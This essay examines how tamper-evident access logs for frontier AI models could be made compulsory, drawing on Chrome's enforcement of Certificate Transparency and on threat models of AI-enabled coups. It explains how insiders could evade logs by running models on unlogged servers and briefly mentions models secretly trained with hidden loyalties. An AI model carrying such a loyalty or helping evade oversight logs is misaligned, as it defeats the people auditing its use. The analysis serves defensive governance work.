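# Chipmakers, cloud hosts and AI developers as enforcers of access logging, and the power this would give them

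## What an access log does, and why someone must refuse unlogged use

An access log for an AI model records who used the model, when, and with what privileges, in a form that lets outsiders detect any later deletion or alteration. The logs discussed here cover frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, which a handful of companies build and run. Most users get a version with safeguards that block certain requests. Privileged access is use of the same model with fewer safeguards than the public gets, and a developer may give it to its own researchers, its executives or a few special customers.

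The idea borrows from website security. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a signed file from a company called a certificate authority (CA). Public logs now hold these certificates, and the logs became universal because Google's browser, Chrome, refused unlogged certificates. Before asking who might play Chrome's role for AI models, it helps to know what a log can and cannot do by itself.

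### Why privileged access is worth logging

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that advanced AI could let someone take over a country with far fewer accomplices. Anyone attempting this has always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries and engineers to keep the networks up. Any of them can refuse, and if enough do, the attempt fails. Advanced AI could do much of their work for a head of state or a company insider who controlled the strongest systems. The same reasoning applies to people who already hold power and want to keep it after they should give it up.

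In their account, one route to a coup is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI capabilities in planning, persuasion or cyber attack that nobody else can match. Another is hidden loyalty, where someone trains a model, perhaps secretly, to serve one person while everyone else relies on it. An access log helps mainly against exclusive access. If an executive spends a month running thousands of copies of an unreleased model with the safeguards off, a log would contain traces that a board or a court could find. A log is much weaker against hidden loyalties, since a model with a secret loyalty could do its damage in ordinary, fully logged sessions. Nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind, so the case rests on reasoning about what future systems could do.

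An ordinary company database would be a poor safeguard here, because the people under suspicion may be able to edit it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for this situation. An untrusted party writes and stores the log, and auditors keep that party honest by demanding proofs. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest keeper from destroying or altering records it holds, but the design can ensure that someone detects the tampering.

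### A log with four entries

Suppose a developer's log for one day reads as follows.

1. 09:00, outside customer, standard safeguards
2. 11:30, senior insider, cyber safeguards off
3. 14:10, safety researcher, all safeguards off
4. 16:45, outside customer, standard safeguards

The log operator, the organisation that runs the log, first computes a hash of each entry. A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula derives from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash. The four entries have hashes h1 to h4. The operator hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, h3 and h4 together to get h34, and then h12 and h34 together to get a single value at the top, the root, R4. This structure is a Merkle tree.

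```
            R4
          /    \
       h12      h34
      /   \    /   \
    h1    h2  h3    h4
```

The web's version of this scheme, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, is an experimental specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force. It adds one precaution. The operator puts a marker byte in front of each entry before hashing it, and a different marker byte in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. Writing H for the hash formula and ‖ for joining two strings end to end:

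- h2 = H(0x00 ‖ entry 2)
- h12 = H(0x01 ‖ h1 ‖ h2)
- R4 = H(0x01 ‖ h12 ‖ h34)

The operator signs the root, R4, and publishes it. This commits the operator to the whole log as it stood at that moment, and the operator cannot later deny having signed it. If the insider behind entry 2 persuades the operator to change "off" to "on", h2 changes, which changes h12 and then the root. Anyone who holds the old signed root can see the mismatch.

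An auditor who has the text of entry 2 may want to confirm that the log contains it. The operator sends her two hashes, h1 and h34. She computes h2 herself, combines it with h1 to get h12, combines that with h34, and compares the result with the signed root. The two hashes she receives are called an inclusion proof, and she can check it without seeing the other three entries. The proof stays small as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a proof of 3 kilobytes, while an older design that chained the entries one after another might have needed 800 megabytes.

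An inclusion check in the evening can't rule out that the operator removed other entries during the day. Suppose the auditor also checked the log at three o'clock, when it had three entries, and kept a copy of its root, R3, which was the hash of h12 and h3 together. To prove that it has only added to the log since then, the operator sends her h12, h3 and h4. She hashes h12 and h3 together and checks the result against R3. She then hashes h3 and h4 together to get h34, combines it with h12, and checks the result against R4. If both match, the first three entries are unchanged and the fourth comes after them. If the operator had dropped entry 2 in the meantime, it could not have found hashes that passed both checks.

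This consistency proof works only if she kept R3. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that if nobody keeps the old roots, an operator could alter a record and recalculate the whole tree without anyone being able to tell.

The last part of the log is the receipt. When someone submits an entry, the operator returns a signed promise to record it or a signed confirmation that it has already done so. For certificates, this receipt is called a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs certificate logs, describes both kinds. In the older design, the receipt is a promise to add the entry within a grace period, which is 24 hours under Chrome's policy. In a newer design, the log issues the receipt only after adding the entry, which causes a delay on the order of seconds. There is reason to prefer the newer design for an AI access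 log, since a person with an unrestricted model could do a lot in 24 hours.

Someone who has never seen the log can check a receipt's signature at once. If the entry never appears in the log, the receipt is evidence against the operator.

### Where the proofs stop

"Verifying a log" may mean any of four checks, according to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*: that the log contains a particular entry, that entries have only been added, that everyone sees the same entries, and that the entries reveal no wrongdoing. The four-entry example covered the first two.

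It is harder to check that everyone sees the same entries. An operator could keep two logs, one with entry 2 for the company's board and one without it for a government inspector, and each would pass every test above. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing can miss this, and they leave the remedy to other work. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors exchange the signed roots they have received and demand proofs that the roots agree, which requires at least one auditor whom nobody can corrupt.

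Looking for wrongdoing in a log requires a reader who understands the entries. An operator can keep an accurate copy of a false entry, such as "standard safeguards" beside a session that had none. transparency.dev compares an unread log to shop cameras that nobody watches, whose footage may help to reconstruct a theft after the thief has gone. The owner of a website's name is the natural reader for certificate logs, because the owner knows which certificates to expect. It's less clear who the natural reader of an AI developer's log would be. A stranger reading entry 3 could not tell an approved safety test from something worse.

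All of this applies only to events that have been logged. Crosby and Wallach mention at the start of their paper that insiders with high-level access may want to tamper with history or act without leaving any record. Their proofs address the tampering by guaranteeing that nobody can secretly hide or change an event "once correctly inserted". They trust whoever generates an event to follow the procedure for inserting it.

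In an access log, that trust would fall on the developer and its insiders, whose conduct the log records. Suppose the senior insider runs the 11:30 session on a server that never contacts the log. The log then has three entries. Every inclusion and consistency proof still works, and an auditor who has kept every root since the first day finds nothing wrong. Someone might still discover the session by other means, such as a colleague who talks or an electricity bill too large for the recorded use. They could then compare what they found with the log, but no calculation on the log's entries would have revealed the session.

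The certificate system had the same gap, and its designers relied on software outside the log to close it. Laurie and colleagues write that the intent is for browsers and similar software to refuse unlogged certificates, "effectively forcing CAs to add all issued certificates to the logs." A CA can still issue a certificate in secret, but the certificate is of little use to a website whose visitors' browsers reject it. Nobody needs to search for missing entries, because anyone who wants to use a certificate must first produce a receipt from the log. Someone would likewise have to refuse unlogged use of an AI model, meaning use that leaves no entry in the access log.

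### Refusing parties, chokepoints and vetoes

A refusing party checks for a receipt and declines to proceed without one. Lawyers have long called people in a similar position gatekeepers, meaning private parties who can block misconduct by withholding their cooperation. A whistleblower, by contrast, can disclose misconduct and hope that someone else acts. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asks when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

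An accountant who refuses to sign the books stops a fraud only if the client can't find another who will. She also has to be able to recognise the fraud without too much effort, and to care enough, or fear the law enough, to turn away a paying client. A signed receipt makes unlogged use easy to recognise, because a computer can check the signature almost instantly. But it doesn't stop the client from going elsewhere, or give anyone a reason to turn away business.

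A chokepoint is a position that one or a few parties hold and that others must pass through because the alternatives are absent or expensive. A party at a chokepoint can veto someone else's use by refusing to supply it, whereas a supplier that refuses anywhere else loses a customer, and the use continues with a more willing supplier.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that states can exploit the central points of global networks to gather information or to deny adversaries access. They call the first the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else, and the second the chokepoint effect. One of their cases is SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by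 2016. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could use it both to watch payments and to cut others off.

The power to see what users do need not come with the power to cut them off. Farrell and Newman find that, in internet communications, the United States could oblige central companies to hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that they exclude other states. Access logging could separate the two powers deliberately. Auditors need to read log entries but not to stop anyone, though reading entries is itself a power of surveillance, with its own dangers. A party responsible for refusing unlogged use could check the receipt alone, without learning what the user did.

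Farrell and Newman write about states, while the candidates for enforcing AI logs are mostly companies. The definition in Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, covers both because it refers to "an actor" that exploits its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Farrell and Newman argue that businesses build central hubs for efficiency and profit, and that governments with jurisdiction over those hubs can then use them as leverage. A company that acquired a veto over AI use might therefore be acquiring it for its government as well.

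A monopolist is the only seller of something and can charge accordingly, whereas the holder of a chokepoint controls who gets through, whatever it charges. After SWIFT turned away La Poste, the French postal company, the European Commission ruled in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopolistic position in international payment messages and had to follow an open access model. Farrell and Newman report that still more institutions then came to use SWIFT and depend on it, so a remedy for the monopoly strengthened the chokepoint. Three suppliers who compete fiercely on price would also form a chokepoint, without any of them being a monopolist, if all three applied the same rule about receipts.

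A regulator's authority comes from statute, which usually also gives the losing side a way to appeal. A company that controls a chokepoint can act without a statute, by changing its software or its terms of sale. Governments sometimes make use of this power. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes firms that must write a right to inspect third parties into their contracts and must pressure or punish the violators they find. He thinks this could help regulators that are short of resources, but warns that a poor design would create a large area of "unaccountable authority".

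An auditor who finds a bad certificate in the certificate logs can ask the certificate authority (CA) to revoke it, or ask the people who maintain browsers' lists of trusted CAs to remove the CA. The auditor has less power than either, and can't make them act if they decline.

The holder of a veto could also refuse a user who has logged everything properly, but that user would know and could complain. If the holder instead let a favoured user through without a receipt, the log would still look complete and outsiders would have no reason to ask questions.

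Frontier models depend in some way on chipmakers, cloud hosts and AI developers. Could any of these companies detect use without a receipt and enforce a refusal? If so, how much power would that give it over everyone who builds or uses these models? This matters because the logs are meant to prevent a few actors from holding such power.

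## How Chrome made certificate logging compulsory

Certificate Transparency is the web's scheme of public certificate logs. Google's Chrome team took three and a half years to make it compulsory, starting in January 2015 with a penalty that many users may not have noticed. By July 2018, Chrome was blocking websites that used new, unlogged certificates.

### From a missing name to a blocked page

In 2011 a widely trusted CA wrongly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it against internet users in Iran. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, describes this as a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker sits between a user and a website and poses as the website. Browsers usually accept a certificate for any website from any CA they trust, so one careless or compromised CA can endanger every website. Software makers stopped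 trusting the offending CA, but website owners still had no reliable way to learn of the next false certificate.

Work on a standard for public logs began in 2012 and produced a first version in 2013. The standard set out how to log a certificate and check a receipt, but CAs were free to ignore it. That September, the Chrome team announced a first logging requirement, which covered only extended-validation (EV) certificates. CAs make extra checks on the organisation behind a website before issuing an EV certificate, and at the time Chrome displayed the organisation's legal name beside the web address.

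From 1 January 2015, Chrome did not show the name if an EV certificate came without receipts. According to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, a guide for website operators and developers, the page still loaded and visitors saw no warning. Chrome also carried a list of older EV certificates that were already in the logs but had no receipts attached, and it kept showing the name for those. At first, the list kept the name showing on more than 70% of EV connections. The list was little used by June 2017, when the Chrome team removed it.

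CAs had more than a year's notice, but Stark and colleagues found that most began putting receipts in their EV certificates only in the month before the deadline. A few continued to leave them out. Verizon's Cybertrust business issued 8,556 EV certificates between January 2015 and July 2018, and only six contained receipts. Its customers may not have minded much that Chrome didn't show their company names.

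The Chrome team was harsher with CAs that had issued certificates improperly. From 1 June 2016, Chrome rejected any new certificate from Symantec, a large CA, unless it had been logged. Symantec let customers remove full domain names from the certificates it sent to the logs, but Chrome did not accept the resulting receipts. Several popular websites had selected this option by accident, so Chrome rejected their certificates. In one week that September, logging failures made up 1.2% of all certificate errors in Chrome, but most sites soon fixed the problem, and the share fell to 0.3% by mid-October.

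The general rule covered every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018, and Chrome began blocking those that broke it in late July. Websites could keep using older certificates until they expired, which avoided a rush to replace them. Stark and colleagues acknowledge that a CA could therefore escape the rule by backdating a new certificate.

### What Chrome checks at each connection

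Suppose a user visits a website whose certificate is valid for 90 days. Before showing the page, Chrome goes through these steps.

1. It checks that the certificate has not expired and traces it back to a CA it trusts. If the user's employer has installed its own private CA on the computer, certificates from that CA need no receipts.
2. It collects the receipts. The CA may have put them inside the certificate, or the website's server may send them separately while setting up the connection.
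3. It checks the signature on each receipt against a list of recognised logs, which Google updates every day.
4. It counts the valid receipts and looks at who runs the logs that signed them.

When the receipts are inside the certificate, Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* currently requires two if the certificate is valid for up to 180 days and three if it is valid for longer. They must come from different logs, and at least two of those logs must have different operators. When the server sends the receipts separately, two from logs with different operators are enough.

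Chrome therefore accepts the 90-day certificate only if its two receipts come from logs run by different companies. Someone who wanted a certificate accepted but hidden from the public would have to corrupt at least two organisations. The second receipt also helps honest websites, because a certificate may remain valid after Chrome stops trusting one of the logs that issued its receipts.

Chrome checks certificates without contacting a log. It accepts a signed promise that the certificate will be logged and does not wait for an inclusion proof. In September 2018 the median check took 1.1 milliseconds. Chrome can refuse a certificate that comes without this promise, but it relies on others to find out whether certificates are logged as promised.

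If the website's own certificate fails, the user sees a full-page warning with the error code ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED. If the certificate for a script or image from another server fails, that part doesn't load, which can break the page without any explanation. Users can click through many of the full-page warnings. In the week ending 2 September 2018, they did so for 49.0% of the logging warnings, compared with 28.2% of all certificate warnings that could be bypassed. Other users switched browsers.

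An organisation can turn the check off for its internal websites on computers it manages. Chrome also stops enforcing the rule if it has gone 70 days without a fresh list of logs, because an outdated list might block honest websites that use newer logs. Google does not treat merely issuing an unlogged certificate as a breach of its rules for CAs, so the CA faces no punishment from Google, but the certificate does not work in Chrome.

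### How far logging had spread

Stark and colleagues used usage statistics from Chrome, which then had more than two billion installations, and error reports from users who had agreed to send them. They also examined three lists of websites with Google's web crawler, read the contents of 36 logs and reviewed 75 discussions in Chrome's help forum. Six of the eight authors worked at Google and one at Cloudflare, so seven were assessing a project in which their employers had invested heavily. Outsiders can read the logs, but they can't repeat the measurements that depend on Chrome's private data.

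In the week ending 1 February 2018, 63.2% of the encrypted connections that Chrome assessed met its receipt rules, as did 71.1% of requests (individual fetches of pages, images and scripts, several of which can share one connection). The general rule was not yet in force, and Chrome would have penalised missing receipts on only 15% of connections. Roughly three-quarters of the compliant connections therefore met a standard that Chrome did not yet enforce against them.

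By the week ending 2 September, the requirement covered 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those complied. These figures give most weight to popular websites, so problems at small ones may not show up. In a week of error reports from early July, before the general rule took effect, 119 websites caused logging errors, compared with 9,649 in the September week. The ten sites that caused the most errors in the September week had no receipts, and eight of them belonged to governments.

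The researchers looked for features that might explain why websites had adopted logging early. The table gives the percentage of compliant websites with each feature. A website can have more than one.

| Possible reason for logging | 10,000 most popular sites | 1.9 million sites visited by Chrome users | 459,000 sites scanned by HTTP Archive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EV certificate | 13.4% | 15.8% | 15.9% |
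| Symantec certificate | 26.8% | 37.7% | 30.8% |
| Cloudflare certificate | 42.4% | 26.6% | 42.5% |
| GlobalSign certificate | 10.3% | 12.3% | 9.4% |

Cloudflare, which sits between many websites and their visitors, logged all the certificates it served, although no browser required this for most of them. Cloudflare may account for up to 42.4% of the compliant sites among the 10,000 most popular. The owners of those sites did not have to do anything, and many may not have known that the logs existed. The figure excludes Cloudflare customers who supplied their own certificates, which Cloudflare also logged.

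Chrome's rules seem to explain much of the rest. Chrome already penalized EV and Symantec certificates that weren't logged. GlobalSign, another CA, began putting receipts in all its certificates in autumn 2017 because it knew the general rule was coming. Some of the logging that looks voluntary in the February figures was therefore preparation for a deadline.

Adoption of certificate logging grew quickly in 2015 and 2016, stalled for much of 2017, and rose again as the 2018 deadline approached. Stark and colleagues doubt that logging would have become widespread without large backers such as Google and Cloudflare. The stall suggests that a large part of the web would have remained uncovered without Chrome's rules, although this can't be tested.

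### Did Google act alone?

Chrome's market share gave Google leverage over certificate authorities (CAs). When the general rule took effect, Computer Weekly's *Google Chrome helps clean up certificate authority industry* put Chrome's share of the browser market at a reported 60%, so a CA could hardly sell certificates that failed for most of a website's visitors.

The Chrome team announced the rule in October 2016 at a meeting of the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers discuss common standards. Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome, then posted the news on Chrome's public mailing list, with a target date of October 2017 (Sleevi, 2016, *Announcement*). He asked anyone with concerns to take them to the Internet Engineering Task Force, preferably within three months. He also posted the news on a forum run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and added there that none of it reflected Mozilla's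 policy.

Some CAs wanted exceptions. Doug Beattie of GlobalSign asked whether a CA that can issue certificates only for a fixed set of domain names could log its own certificate once, instead of logging every website certificate it issued. Sleevi said no. Bruce Morton of Entrust, another CA, asked what he could offer customers who preferred to keep their domain names private. Sleevi replied that those customers could use a private CA or switch off the check on their own computers.

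The industry did not resist the decision, and two weeks after the announcement the PKI Consortium's *Google Certificate Transparency (CT) to Expand to All Certificates Types* (2016) applauded it and pointed out that CAs had been supporting logging for EV certificates for more than two years.

The Chrome team did give way on the deadline. In February 2017 it held a two-day conference for 55 people, including CAs, log operators, academics and other browser makers. In *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, Sleevi (2017) then moved the deadline to April 2018, mainly to give other browsers time to develop their own support. He also wanted more reliable logs and better controls for companies with internal websites.

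In February 2018, O'Brien sent CAs a final notice, *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome*, and asked them to report on their progress. In reply, Beattie disclosed that some of GlobalSign's receipts were invalid. GlobalSign had sent the logs a preliminary version of each certificate, and the final version sometimes listed the same details in a different order, so the receipt no longer matched. He expected to fix this before the deadline, but wondered how many other CAs had faulty receipts without knowing it.

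Google's Chrome team alone set the rule and the date and decided which exceptions to allow. CAs could object, but they had no vote. Google still needed many others to carry out the decision. If CAs had not been ready to supply receipts, and log operators to sign them, blocking unlogged certificates would have caused severe disruption. A company that wanted to refuse unlogged use of AI models would need similar preparations, or enforcement would immediately stop a lot of legitimate work.

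### Apple and Mozilla follow

Apple also began with EV certificates. Basile (2019), in *Continued Operation of Logs with Planned Turn Down Dates*, recalls that iOS 11 and macOS 10.13 withheld EV status from certificates without receipts. Some important Apple services would connect only with EV status, so losing it could matter more on Apple's systems than a missing name did in Chrome.

Apple's general rule came soon after Chrome's. Spann and Basile (2018), in *Apple Program Updates*, announced that the rule would cover certificates issued after 15 October 2018 and that Apple would enforce it late that year. DigiCert (2018), a CA, noted that Apple had taken its list of trusted logs from Chrome. The rule applied to apps on Apple devices as well as to Safari, so an unlogged certificate could cut an app off from its own servers.

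Google later followed Apple in one respect. *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* (Wilson, 2021) required receipts from more than one log operator, and a third receipt for certificates valid for more than 180 days. Both rules applied to certificates issued from 21 April 2021, although Apple's software did not at first enforce the operator rule, to avoid clashing with other browsers. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) dropped the requirement that one receipt come from a Google log and instead required receipts from two different operators, starting with certificates issued on 15 April 2022. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency policies diverge with Apple's update* says that this brought the two companies' policies back into line.

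Mozilla took much longer. In 2018 Firefox had experimental code for checking receipts, but it slowed the browser, and Mozilla left it off by default. Some of Firefox's developers also doubted that the security benefits justified the work. In *Certificate Transparency*, Kaply (2024) told companies that Mozilla had turned enforcement on in test versions and asked them to check their internal websites. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2025) announced enforcement in Firefox 135, released on 4 February 2025, more than six years after Chrome began blocking pages under its general rule.

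Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, explained that Firefox would essentially require two receipts and take its list of trusted logs from Google's. Keeler added that website operators should not need to change anything if their sites already worked in Chrome and Safari.

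## Why one browser's refusal was enough

When Chrome began blocking unlogged certificates in July 2018, no other browser required logging for every new certificate, and an impatient user could simply open one of them. CAs complied all the same. Six features of Chrome's position help to explain why, and they can serve as conditions for any refusing party:

1. It stands in the path of every use that it needs to control.
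2. It can verify a receipt cheaply.
3. It is independent of the logged party, whose conduct the log records.
4. Its refusal costs the logged party more than logging does.
5. It can bear its own losses from refusing.
6. A few intermediaries can do the work of logging for everyone else.

These conditions come from a single success, so some may have helped without being essential. In the same years, Google gave up on key pinning, another defence against false certificates. That failure is evidence about the role of intermediaries.

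### A cheap check in the right place

A certificate does nothing until a browser accepts it. Neither the CA nor the website can choose which browser a visitor uses, and every visitor who uses Chrome runs Chrome's check. Google could therefore decide whether a certificate worked for Chrome users, but it had no direct control over whether it worked in other browsers.

That still covered a lot of traffic. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, recorded 26.5 billion encrypted connections leaving the University of California at Berkeley between April 2017 and May 2018. In two-thirds of them, the user's software signalled that it could accept receipts from the website's server. This is only a rough guide to how many connections a strict browser could have affected, because software that can accept receipts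 doesn't necessarily require them.

Stark and colleagues found that, during one week of September 2018, Chrome took 1.9 milliseconds on average to verify a connection's receipts, and less than 13.3 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Validating the certificate took 88 milliseconds on average, so checking the receipts added little to a delay that users already accepted.

Building a reliable check was harder. In autumn 2016, a bug made out-of-date copies of Chrome show logging errors for many websites whose certificates were properly logged. A refusing party that makes this mistake punishes people who followed the rules and can't fix the problem themselves.

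### Independence from the certificate authorities

A CA that refused its own unlogged certificates would have turned away its own customers. Google's main interest was in a web that people trusted. *Mission Accomplished?*, by Amann, Gasser and colleagues, describes it as a corporation whose business is heavily web-based and which also makes a very popular browser. The false certificate of 2011 had also been for Google's own domains.

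Some log operators were less independent. Symantec was also a CA, with a record of issuing improper certificates, and its main log had signed 18.4% of the receipts inside certificates in the Berkeley traffic. Chrome's rules at that time required one receipt from a Google log and one from another operator's log, so Symantec could not meet them with receipts from its own logs alone.

Even an independent browser maker may hesitate to punish a large CA. The 2018 paper *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem* reports that none of the CAs that had lost browsers' trust after an incident was among the ten largest. Symantec had issued hundreds of improper certificates, and its immediate penalty was compulsory logging. Browsers eventually stopped trusting it, but they did so "very gradually" between 2016 and 2018, according to the security blog Educated Guesswork.

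Removing a large CA breaks the websites of all its customers, including the honest ones. Refusing only its unlogged certificates does much less damage, because the CA can fix the problem by logging the next certificate it issues. Google could therefore credibly threaten a CA of any size with this penalty.

### What refusal cost each side

Scheitle and colleagues found that logging remained relatively weak after the announcement of October 2016. As the new deadline and its penalty approached, the five largest CAs, which issued 99% of certificates in April 2018, greatly increased their logging, with pronounced jumps from March. That month Let's Encrypt, one of the largest, began sending more than two million certificates a day to the logs. By mid-May, 68.7% of the certificates the researchers found in an internet scan contained receipts.

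Logging required new software and some care. In their traffic records and scans, the researchers found 16 certificates, from four CAs, that contained invalid receipts, and attributed them all to early implementation problems. This was a small burden compared with losing customers whose websites no longer opened in Chrome. Verizon had been able to ignore the earlier penalty, a missing company name, because it did so little harm.

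Google took a risk too. Users clicked through logging errors at about the same rate before and after the general rule took effect. In the week ending 2 July 2018, they clicked through 47.8% of logging errors, compared with 28.0% of all the certificate errors that Chrome let them bypass. The rate for warnings about phishing and malicious software was 4.9%. Stark and colleagues leave open why people ignored the logging errors so often. The warning's design probably wasn't the reason, since Chrome used nearly the same screen for every certificate error. The websites may have mattered more, since people need to reach their bank and four of the ten sites that caused the most logging errors that week were financial services.

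A user who clicks through a warning defeats the refusal for that visit, but one who changes browser may not come back. In 14 of the 75 help-forum threads that the researchers read (19%), users said that the site worked in another browser or that they would use one. One had downloaded a rival browser, "which im starting to like." The threads show that leaving was easy, but they can't be used to estimate how many users Google lost, because people who post in help forums are not typical users and many of these threads came from the bug of autumn 2016.

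Google could bear these losses because the errors were rare. Logging failures made up 0.02% of Chrome's full-page certificate errors in early February 2018 and 3.4% in the first weeks after the general rule took effect. A browser with few users could have lost them just as easily, and CAs would have had less reason to fix the certificates that were driving them away.

### Key pinning, and why market share did not suffice

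Google had initially championed key pinning, according to The Register's *RIP HPKP* (2017). Every certificate contains a public key, a long number that the browser uses to check that it has reached the right website. Key pinning let a website send the browser a list of acceptable keys and set how long the list would last. On later visits, the browser refused any certificate that did not lead back to a key on the list. A false certificate from a careless CA would usually fail this test.

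An honest website could fail this check too. Suppose a shop tells browsers to remember its keys for 60 days, then loses the keys in the first week. It can buy a new certificate, but returning customers may be locked out until the 60 days are over. An attacker who obtained a false certificate could also tell visitors' browsers to remember his own keys, and they would then refuse the real shop.

Few website owners took the chance. In October 2017, Palmer (2017) announced in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove* that Chrome would drop key pinning. He cited an August 2016 count in which only 375 of the million most popular websites used it, and said that owners found it hard to choose a list of keys that would work for every visitor. Neither Safari nor Microsoft's Edge supported key pinning. In November 2019, Keeler (2019) announced in *intent to unship* that Firefox would remove it too.

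Some who replied to Palmer thought Google was giving up too soon. One argued that a measure like this might need 10 or 15 years to catch on, since most website owners are slow even to install software updates. Phillip Hallam-Baker was not surprised by the low take-up, because most website owners worry far more about their sites going offline than about confidentiality.

Website owners had to do almost nothing to have their certificates logged. Amann and colleagues scanned 193 million domain names in April 2017 and compared how widely each security measure was used with how much work and risk it involved. Three of their results concern logging and key pinning.

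| Measure | Work for the website owner | Risk of making the site unavailable | Domains using it |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Receipts inside the certificate | none | none | 7.0 million |
| Receipts sent by the website's server | high | none | 27,759 |
| Key pinning | high | high | 6,616 |

The first two rows are the more useful comparison, because both concern logging and Chrome accepted both kinds of receipt. Millions of websites had receipts when a CA put them in the certificate, but far fewer did when someone had to set up the server to send them. The extra work doesn't explain all of the gap, since a website whose certificate already contained receipts had no need to send more.

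Companies with the right staff could manage the harder method. Stark and colleagues found that servers sent 48% of the receipts that Chrome received in one week of early 2018, mostly because a few large organisations, such as the networks that deliver popular websites, had set up their servers to do this. With either method, a small number of companies did the work for a large part of the web.

Chrome never tried to force websites to pin their keys by refusing those that hadn't. If it had done so in August 2016, it would have blocked nearly all of the million most popular websites, and its users would have left for a browser that opened them. Chrome could use its market share to press a few dozen CAs into changing their software, but not to make millions of website owners do difficult and risky work.

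Relying on a few companies has a drawback. Scheitle and colleagues found that the large CAs used only a small selection of logs, and that one of Cloudflare's logs had performance problems under the load. Chrome's developers then discussed whether to stop accepting it.

### A model of the choice to comply

A simple model shows how some of these conditions combine. Suppose a logged party cares only about gains and losses that it can put a price on, and let:

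- R be the value of the business at stake
- s be the share of that business that passes the refusing party
- d be the part of that share that can reroute, for example by switching to another browser
- C be the cost of logging
- V be the value of secrecy, meaning whatever the logged party gains from unlogged use and would lose by logging it

If the logged party refuses to log, it loses s(1 − d)R. If it logs, it pays C and gives up V. It therefore complies if

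s(1 − d)R > C + V

All the numbers in the table are invented, although the 0.6 in the first row is close to Chrome's reported market share in 2018. R is 100 and C is 2 throughout.

| Case | s | d | Loss from refusal | V | C + V | Complies? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Ordinary CA, popular browser | 0.6 | 0.2 | 48 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Ordinary CA, minor browser | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 3 | no |
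| Company planning a power grab, all its business at stake | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,002 | no |

In the first row, 60 of the CA's 100 units of business pass through the browser and a fifth of those can reroute, so the CA would lose 48. In the second row, only 10 units pass through the browser and nine can reroute, so the CA would lose one unit and would prefer that to paying three.

Chrome's result would hold even if many users ignored its errors. If d in the first row were 0.478, the share of logging errors that users clicked through in July 2018, the CA's loss would still be about 31. A click-through rate is only a rough stand-in for rerouted business, but the margin would be wide.

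The formula probably understates the pressure on a CA, because it assumes a CA loses business piece by piece. A website owner wants one certificate that works for every visitor. An owner who learns that half of those visitors will see a warning is likely to buy from another CA, and the first CA then loses the whole sale. AI use is easier to divide, because a company could run its ordinary work with a supplier that demands receipts and a secret project with one that does not.

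### When secrecy is worth more than the business

V is small for an ordinary CA, which makes its money by selling certificates and gains little from hiding them. Some of its customers want secrecy, usually for innocent reasons. The domain names in a certificate can reveal a new service or a company's internal systems. Scheitle and colleagues used certificates of their own as bait and found outsiders using the logs to pick targets for scanning within minutes of issue. But customers with internal websites could turn to private CAs, which Chrome exempted from logging, so a public CA had little to gain by holding out. A CA with improper certificates to hide would value secrecy more, though it would still have to weigh that against its sales.

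Someone planning to seize power with an AI model, by contrast, stands to gain control of a country, and early discovery could ruin the plan and send them to prison. In the third row of the table, V is ten times the value of the whole business. Refusal can never cost the company more than R, which is 100, so no market share would be large enough to make it comply. The same is true whenever V is greater than R.

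The person making the choice may not bear the loss. If an executive used the company's model for a coup, the shareholders and staff would pay for the lost business, while the executive would get most of the power. An executive who expects to control the government may also expect to get the business back.

Commercial pressure therefore has to give way to technical prevention, which means arranging things so that unlogged use fails. Let q be the chance that unlogged use works if someone attempts it. Secrecy is then worth qV on average, and the condition becomes

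s(1 − d)R > C + qV

With the numbers in the third row, the company complies only if q is below 0.098, or about one chance in ten. If the planner bears only part of the company's loss, q has to be lower still. R, which matters a lot for an ordinary CA, has little effect here, and the outcome depends almost entirely on how well the refusing party can block the use itself.

Chrome's refusal put commercial pressure on CAs, which wanted to keep their customers. It also hindered attackers, who don't care about a CA's sales. A fake website with an unlogged certificate doesn't open normally in Chrome, although the victim may click through the warning or try another browser. With an AI model, the person who sees the warning could be the one planning the coup, so a refusal that the user can override would be useless. For websites with certain security settings, Chrome already shows the error with no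 option to continue.

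## What Google gained by enforcing, and what limited it

Browser makers could refuse a CA's certificates long before logging became compulsory, and they had done so after the false certificate of 2011. Compulsory logging added to this power. For several years every CA needed a receipt from one of Google's own logs, and Google could later use the dates on receipts to punish a CA more precisely. Meanwhile, Google wrote more and more rules that had little to do with logging. It accepted some limits, though it could undo most of them itself.

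### A receipt from Google for every certificate

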